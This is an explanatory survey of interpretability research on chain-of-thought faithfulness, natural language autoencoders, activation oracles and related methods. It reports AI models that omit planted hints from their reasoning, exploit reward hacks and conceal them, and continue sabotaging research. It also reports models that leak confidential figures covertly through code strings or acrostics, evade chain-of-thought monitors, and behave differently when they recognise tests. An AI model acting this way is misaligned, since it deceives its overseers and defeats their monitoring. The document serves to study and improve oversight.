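They found two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

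When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. That method correctly justifies 95, but it isn't the one the circuit used. Claude probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to add through whatever weights gave the right answers.

The traced circuit is only an approximation, although the researchers also suppressed features to check for the expected effects. More importantly, Claude gave its description after the answer, so the description could not have helped produce it. If Claude had written out the columns first, that text would have fed into the answer, as it did when Qwen added 13-digit numbers.

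In another case from the same study, the written reasoning did come before the answer. The researchers asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. Claude, which had no calculator, wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. In the circuit, however, it reached 0.8 by working backwards from the 4 in the question, the reverse of the order it wrote down. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

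### Planted hints

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work for each example. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used a test that takes less work and resembles the stockings experiment. They gave a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, an answer placed in the question's metadata, or a notice that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

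Some switches would have happened anyway, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the share α of switches that the hint caused:

α = 1 - q / ((n - 2) × p)

Here n is the number of options, p is how often the model moves to the hinted answer, and q is how often it moves to any of the others. Suppose there are four options, and the model moves to the hinted one in 30% of cases and to one of the other two in 6%. Chance would account for about 3 of the 30 percentage points, so α = 0.9. If the model mentioned the hint in 22.5% of its switches, the corrected rate would be 22.5% / 0.9 = 25%.

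Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, averaged over six kinds of hint. When the hint was the notice about unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

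Results for other models vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026), which surveys this research, describes a test in which three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1) were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That test used only one exam and one type of hint, in which somebody expresses an opinion. The paper also cites evidence that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured.

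Newer models are not always better. Anthropic started Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, partway through a task whose earlier steps had begun to compromise some research. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that it continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it continued, its outputs were also much more likely to depart from its written reasoning.

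### What a hint score leaves open

The 25% rate measures how often a chain of thought mentions a hint that experimenters planted. The comparison is sound because they know about the hint and can remove it. But a model that mentioned every planted hint could still leave out influences that nobody tested. An average also cannot show whether a particular chain of thought is faithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It tested three small models from Meta and Google with the remark about a Stanford professor. The remark might make a model consider option B more closely, and the model might then write down real evidence for B and rely on it. The text would be incomplete, but the reasons in it would have helped cause the answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it, and a search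 for the relevant words would wrongly count this as honesty.

To find out whether the written steps matter, researchers can change them. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier study of Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after researchers delete the second half of the argument, the model probably did not need that half. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model was using the text. This method tests Davidson's condition directly, but it has the weakness shown by the climber example, because a step can affect the answer in a way other than the one it describes. For example, the words "let me check" might help only by giving the network more tokens to compute with.

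### Whether written reasoning explains anything

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. Besides the hint experiments, they cite cases where a model corrects an error without mentioning the correction. For example, a model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 when it is actually 13, then use 13 to calculate the perimeter. The right number must have come from something other than the written steps.

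Barez and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in how these networks work. A network carries out many computations in parallel, while a text sets out one step at a time, so the text can be at most a selective summary. Networks also often have several routes to the same answer, which is why deleting a written step may not change it. They think people can keep using chains of thought, but want anyone who relies on one, in medicine or law for instance, to check it against the model's internals first.

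Researchers on the other side accept most of this evidence but think it comes from tasks that are too easy. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish written reasoning that rationalises an answer from written reasoning that computes it. A model can adopt an answer suggested by a professor without writing anything, so any reasoning it writes is optional. But if a task takes more consecutive steps than the network can perform before it writes the next token, the model has to write down intermediate results.

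METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, examined this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers adapted the hint experiments to use clues that a model had to work out. When the calculation was too complicated to do without writing, the models almost always wrote it down, which revealed that they were using the clue. Even when the text was not strictly faithful, another model reading it could usually detect whether the clue had been used.

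METR's result is a good reason to read the text to find out what a model is doing. It is a weaker reason to call the text an explanation, because each written step still comes from a computation that the text does not describe. The argument also applies only to tasks that a model cannot do without writing, and there were fewer of those by late 2026.

### Reasoning that models no longer write

Researchers measure this ability with a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the horizon without written reasoning was doubling about once a year. Other researchers had found that with written reasoning it doubled every 182 days on software tasks. Redwood Research concluded that most of the progress since GPT-4 had come from reasoning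 that models write down, where people can read it.

GPT-6 Astra does not fit that trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model competition mathematics problems to solve without writing down any reasoning. Its time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase is slightly more than three doublings, or about three years of progress at the rate Redwood Research found, though Redwood used different problems. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its time horizon.

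Anthropic has seen a similar change. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and gives this as one reason for his team's new priorities.

OpenAI also measured monitorability, which is how well someone can infer what a model did from what it wrote. A second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and answers a question such as whether a planted hint influenced the result. The score multiplies two rates:

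g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it clears none of the uninfluenced ones.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none, because the gap narrows when the chains of thought are longer. In two of the tests, however, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. The change OpenAI planted shifted Astra's answers, but Astra wrote what looked like an independent rationale in its reasoning. On one of these tests, a set of health questions, Astra acknowledged the planted information in its final answers more often than its predecessor did, so it could disclose in an answer what it had left out of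 its reasoning.

A higher score does not always mean that a model is more open, either. In a test where Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both secretly passed on confidential figures, a monitor that saw only their actions and outputs caught Astra more often. OpenAI found that Astra was no less inclined to hide the figures. It put them in conspicuous strings of code, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

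Astra can also shape its written reasoning on request. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about their style or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, the question was which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and the instruction was to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and still answered correctly. That text clearly doesn't explain how Astra reached the answer, but a more plausible text might have had just as little to do with it.

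On hard tasks, a model still has to reason where a monitor can see it. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems while it wrote software, using problems that normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. This supports METR's argument for tasks of that length. The outlook is worse for shorter tasks, and *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

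Developers could also limit unwritten reasoning in advance. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring how much step-by-step thinking a model could do without writing it down. Developers can work this out before training from the planned architecture, the training recipe and how they intend to run the model. The measure ignores some later training choices that can make the text harder to interpret. It also gives only an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten, and doesn't show what that reasoning is. To find that out, researchers have to go back to the activations, which some now try to translate into sentences.

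## Translating activations into sentences and scoring the result

In May 2026, Anthropic released natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations at one point in a text into a few short passages of English. A second network tries to rebuild the activations from the English alone, and a numerical score measures how closely the result matches the originals.

### From numbers to text and back

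An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it into a more compact form. In this case the compact form is ordinary text. The method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model, which stays fixed, processes a text. Researchers record its activation h at one position and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
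2. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt with instructions to explain a vector, and h takes the place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes an explanation z of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and produces a new list of numbers, AR(z).

Training tries to make the new list match the old one, by reducing the loss

L = average of ‖h - AR(z)‖²

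The expression inside the average is the squared distance between the two lists. To get it, one subtracts them number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 - L / (average of ‖h - h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that outputs h̄ regardless of the text scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

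Suppose there were only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor turns the explanation of (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. With an equal error for the other activation, the FVE is 1 - 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. If the reconstructor produces (0.96, 0.28) instead, and the error for the other activation is again equal, both errors fall to 0.08 and the FVE rises to 0.84.

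The reconstructor learns through small corrections that bring its output closer to h. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The loss does not require the explanations to be readable English. In some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. An untrained copy of the model also writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore added a starting stage. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features that a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training, which penalised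 drifting too far from the starting style, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Claude saw only the snippets, not the activations. So the explanations sound like descriptions of a model's thoughts partly because they imitate Claude's guesses about those thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### What the explanations revealed about Claude

One experiment asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The explanation for the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before Claude had written any of that line. To test whether this was a plan, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to Claude's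 activation at the line break:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited text) - AR(original text)

The number α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the change might have made that word more likely regardless of what Claude was planning. In another experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt, which holds background instructions, included code that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanations and applied the difference,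 Claude gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the explanation captured something that influenced the choice, because the edit changed only the words about reward. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The method also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, the explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian, starting before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Claude still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples.

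The most systematic test was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the models that score AI answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor won if it discovered the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, auditors with natural language autoencoders won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while auditors without the autoencoders won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

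The advantage disappeared when the auditor could search just the documents from the first part of training, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately. Success also depended on which layer the verbaliser was trained on. One trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

Another reason for caution is that the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already contained the invented study. When it named the study, the name may have come partly from those weights as well as from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that the output of earlier verbalisers often reflected their own stored knowledge instead of the target model's. This might not matter to an auditor looking for a clue, but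 it matters to anyone who wants to know what the activation contained.

### How many of the claims are true

The explanation for the couplet also quoted earlier lines that did not exist, including "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." Researchers use the term confabulation for fluent text that contains false claims without marking them as guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split explanations of Opus 4.6's activations into claims and check each one against the text given to Opus. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations.

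The false claims were usually related to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for repeated themes. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. All these results concern claims about the text, and nobody could check claims about what Claude was thinking in the same way.

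Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although training should gradually remove false claims if true ones help reconstruction more. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

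The same explanations were still very informative. Lek and colleagues gave another model an explanation without the original text and asked it to choose the true continuation from ten options. It chose correctly at least 96% of the time. In one example, the original text said that "Jonn Hart" was a stage name and gave the singer's real name. The explanation gave three different real names, all wrong, but a reader could still tell that the text was about somebody's real name.

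### Starting from false descriptions

Lek and colleagues cite a July 2026 study in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested how much the starting stage matters. Zhang and Turner trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the starting stage.

In the simplest version, every description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed," a line associated with the Roman senator Cato, and the verbaliser learned to add it to everything it wrote. The main training removed this sentence completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the way through. Zhang and Turner then had Claude add a love of Carthage to the descriptions, so that one began "List-completion momentum, like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". Carthage still appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps, but in only 0.6% after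 200. By the end there were 2 mentions in 1,000 explanations, one of them about Carthage College, with no sign of affection for the city.

They think the cause was probably the 150-token limit on each explanation. A sentence that is the same for every activation does not help the reconstructor tell activations apart, so it wastes space. On this account, training removed the sentence because it was useless rather than because it was false.

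For the main experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every statement in its descriptions false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares the autoencoder trained from these descriptions with a normal one. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, since nobody can check it against the model's computation.

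| Starting descriptions | FVE when the reconstructor read Claude's descriptions | FVE after full training | Plausible claims at the start of the main training | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up with almost the same score, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Training made the second autoencoder very slightly more truthful but made the normal one considerably less truthful.

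Zhang and Turner offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that the reconstruction relies mostly on a few true statements. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. Earlier work had found that deleting the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other paragraphs had little effect. When Zhang and Turner started an autoencoder from final paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Their other explanation is that the false claims still varied with the text in a regular way, which the reconstructor could learn to decode.

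The study used one small and fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup. Even its normal verbaliser produced much less truthful explanations than the one for Opus 4.6, so a larger model might be less affected by false starting descriptions. But the Opus autoencoder's FVE was 0.61, lower than both scores in this study, so a higher score doesn't guarantee more truthful explanations.

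### Why false sentences can score well

A simple argument shows why the score cannot rule out false explanations. Suppose a verbaliser always writes "cat" when an activation is about dogs, and "dog" when it is about cats. A reconstructor trained alongside it can learn to read "cat" as dog, and the reconstruction will be just as good. More generally, let σ be any rule that exchanges texts one for one, and let AR′ be a reconstructor that undoes the exchange before doing anything else. Then

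‖h - AR′(σ(z))‖² = ‖h - AR(z)‖²

The exchanged texts get exactly the same reconstruction score as the originals, whether or not they are true. Only the starting stage and the penalty on style favour the usual meanings of words. The score measures whether the words carry information about the activation, but not whether they are true, which is what readers want to know.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of this kind in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser used false wording that its reconstructor relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only a little, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. These tests would miss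 the exchange of cats and dogs, because a French translation would preserve it.

Dingeto found a different problem in a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. When he replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time, only about 2% of the replacements noticeably changed the reconstruction. He calls this a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter. Paraphrasing the whole explanation did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The score apparently depended on the general subject, so most of the details could be wrong without noticeably lowering it.

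Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even a perfect reconstruction would leave the most important claims untested. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second is about what the state does, and replacing it with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. They compare this to a witness whose description of a suspect is good enough for the police to find him but does not establish what he did.

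Lek and colleagues point out that the score can also fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (-1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, -1). The correct description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But the remaining two point in opposite directions, so any guess of length 1 still has an average squared error of 2, the same as with no text. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text. If the noisy copy could have come from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the word "horizontal" identifies the activation as (1, 0), and the verbaliser earns a reward for it.

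With this change, the share of unsupported claims for Google's Gemma-3-12B fell from 77.8% to 60.8%, and the explanations stayed about as useful. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 83.7% to 71.9%. Most claims were still unsupported, and the new reward doesn't measure whether they are true either.

### Asking questions and labelling features

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In an example from Anthropic, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and researchers questioned the oracle to uncover the word. Researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they already know, such as what a model was told to talk about in the conversation that produced the activations.

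Researchers can ask an oracle about whatever interests them, but the question can hint at the answer. If someone asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle might answer yes because the question suggests it. The verbaliser receives no such question, so its mentions of Russian were stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rewording could shift an oracle's scores by about 10% in either direction.

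*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when asked for specifics. Many of their apparent successes could have come from paraphrasing text near the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes changes to the training data that modestly but significantly reduced both vagueness and confabulation.

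Scored labels are an older approach, which Tigges and colleagues used for single neurons. A model that sees only the label of a neuron or feature predicts which new texts will activate it, or how strongly, and the score measures the accuracy of these predictions. Unlike a reconstructor, this model normally hasn't been trained together with the one that wrote the label, so it interprets words in their ordinary sense. If a dog feature were labelled "cats", the predictions would fail. The score is therefore a better test of whether a label is true. However, Šekrst and Geld note that a label can score well by describing something that merely tends to occur alongside whatever the feature responds to, a limit that researchers at OpenAI recognised when they introduced the method.

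By this stricter test, many labels do badly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used labels to predict which features of a sparse autoencoder were active in Google's Gemma 2 9B. About 50 of the 131,000 features were active at a time, and the labels identified only about 40% of those. They correctly ruled out 90% of the inactive features but wrongly marked the other 10%, about 13,000 features, as active. The correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths was only 0.1 to 0.2. A label can therefore give a fair idea of a feature's subject but be too imprecise to replace the activation values.

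### Checks that do not depend on the score

One way to detect a private code is to replace the reconstructor with one that never saw the verbaliser's output during training. When Dingeto did this in his artificial settings, the coded wording lost most of its influence, while true claims kept theirs. He also proposes training the target model so that a probe can easily read chosen facts from its activations. In a small language model trained this way, the probe scored a true claim higher than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training. The training protects only facts chosen in advance, and it requires changing the model under study.

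Another check is whether the questions can be answered without the activations. Li and colleagues gave one model only the original text and a question, and compared its answers with those of earlier verbalisers that had access to activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model and the better verbaliser both averaged 64% across six sets of factual questions. With a Mistral model, the text-only version did better, at 68% against 61%. Good results on such questions therefore don't show that a verbaliser has revealed anything about the target model's thinking.

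Claims about a model's beliefs are the hardest to check. Anthropic used its autoencoders to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, and found them on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark but in less than 1% of real conversations. To test the measurement, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic, which tended to reduce the signs. They also pushed Claude's activations towards or away from awareness of testing, and the signs increased or decreased accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But they argue that the experiments do not show that Claude believed it was being tested, because a state that responded only to artificial-looking prompts would have produced the same results.

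An explanation should also help people predict what a model will do when circumstances change, as Woodward's account requires. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with thousands of edits to real prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30, so the original names had caused the mistake. An AI predictor had to say in advance whether each edit would change the model's behaviour. It did no better with natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or labelled features than with the transcript alone, even though several of the researchers had helped develop these tools.

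The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit had an effect. This result counts against treating an explanation as an account of why the model acted as it did. The test did not measure whether explanations are useful for suggesting experiments, which is how researchers used them with the Russian replies, because the predictor was not allowed to alter the prompt or the activations.

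## Explaining at a higher level: the global workspace study

Some researchers think an account of a network's reasoning should start with something larger than neurons, features or single activations. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that people understand complex systems better from the top down than part by part. In their view, years of research on mechanisms have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave because the field started from a flawed assumption. Marr's bottle of gas fits their argument, since people can predict its pressure without following the particles. But it isn't obvious that a network is like a gas, and explaining some systems' behavior, such as why a clock runs slow, requires looking at their parts.

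### Choosing problems with a measurable payoff

Some researchers who had spent years studying mechanisms came to partly share this pessimism. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter for the safety of powerful AI, and measures its progress with "proxy tasks". A good proxy task has a clear result, and success at it should make the researchers more confident that they are nearing their real goal.

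The team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, was one reason for the change. Its researchers found designs that reproduced a model's activations more accurately, but they couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. They learned more from testing predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, they expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

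*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a success at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing alignment tests dropped to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at noticing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from Sonnet's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how Sonnet recognised a test. Nanda reports that this simple method worked better than more complex ones, and his team recommends trying simple methods first.

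### The case for continuing with mechanisms

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued the opposite in April 2025. He called for more work on mechanisms and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He pointed out that the law requires an explanation for some decisions. AI systems also predict DNA and protein sequences well, but biologists often learn little from the predictions unless someone can work out the patterns behind them.

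Nanda has become less hopeful and, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. But his team accepts that reverse-engineering might succeed with enough time and investment. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on it.

Other researchers worry about what the field will lose. One commenter on the DeepMind team's post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had developed those theories. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if studies of a network's internals have to outperform methods that ignore the internals, the field will keep only the work that does, whether or not it helped anyone understand the network.

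The Sonnet example supports both sides. A simple subtraction gave a useful warning when nobody had a full explanation. But it removed only part of Sonnet's awareness, so 8% might be well below the rate at which Sonnet would misbehave if it believed the situation was real. A better account of the mechanism could help researchers find out how much awareness was left.

### Global workspace theory

Researchers can also start with a high-level theory and test it with exact measurements. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this with a theory about the human mind.

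Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on neurons. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. "Conscious" here means only that the information is available for reasoning, speech and action, which philosophers call access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has any subjective experience.

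They took five properties from research on conscious access and looked for them in Claude:

- Report: people can put the information into words when someone asks.
- Control: they can deliberately call it to mind and hold it there.
- Reasoning: they use it when they think step by step.
- Flexible use: they can apply the same piece of information to many different tasks.
- Selectivity: most of what the brain does, such as keeping its balance, goes on without it.

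Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the results and published their replies in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The contributors include Dehaene, Naccache, Nanda, and four researchers who study possible consciousness in AI systems.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues began with report, because they could turn it into a calculation. For each layer ℓ, they computed

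J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

over positions t in a text, positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 prompts similar to ordinary training text. Here h_ℓ(t) is the running vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the vector after the last layer. The expression inside the average is a Jacobian matrix, a table that gives the change in each number of the final vector for a tiny change in each number of the earlier one. Because t′ can come after t, the average includes effects on words that the model might write later.

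To read an activation h, the researchers replace all the remaining layers with this one table:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Multiplying by W_U normally turns the final vector into a score for each token, and norm rescales the vector before that step. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output.

A small example shows why J_ℓ helps. Suppose the running vector has only two numbers, and the later layers usually swap them. The model's score for "spider" is the first number of the final vector. If the activation is (0, 3), multiplying it by J_ℓ gives (3, 0), so "spider" scores 3 before rescaling. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and would give "spider" a score of 0.

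An activation might make a word more likely on one prompt only because of something peculiar to that prompt. Averaging over a thousand prompts should mostly cancel out such effects and leave the general tendency.

Another method, the tuned lens, trains a table to predict the model's output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to skip the intermediate steps and go straight to the answer. Nanda explains that a prediction can use anything that usually accompanies a concept, including ideas the model hasn't worked out yet. A derivative describes a change too small to trigger the processing that would work out those ideas, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

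The lens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than numbers in the running vector, so without some restriction, combinations of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore defined the "J-space" as the set of vectors of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + ... + c_k v_k, with every c at least 0

where each v is the direction for some token and k is usually no more than 25. When they looked for the closest match to Claude's activations, this small set of directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

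### Swapping a spider for an ant

A list of words could be a by-product of reasoning that happens elsewhere, so the researchers changed the activations to see what followed. To swap two concepts, they measured how much of each one's direction an activation contained and exchanged the amounts:

new h = h + V(σ(c) - c)

V holds the two directions, c holds the amount of each, and σ swaps the amounts. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap, and everything else stays the same.

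One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude normally answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. After the swap, Claude answered 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, a swap made the expected new answer the most likely one 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

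The swap might have changed the answer directly, if the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, typically by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that Claude represents the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of an activation. Without using the lens, they found each concept's direction by averaging activations from prompts that involved the concept. They then split the direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each separately.

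| Task | Share of variance inside the J-space | Success when swapping that part | Success when swapping the rest | Same, with the concept's J-space part held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item you are thinking of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

Success in the naming task meant that the new item became one of Claude's five most likely answers, while the questions required the new answer to be the most likely one. In both tasks, the small part had most of the effect, and much of the remainder's effect also depended on the J-space.

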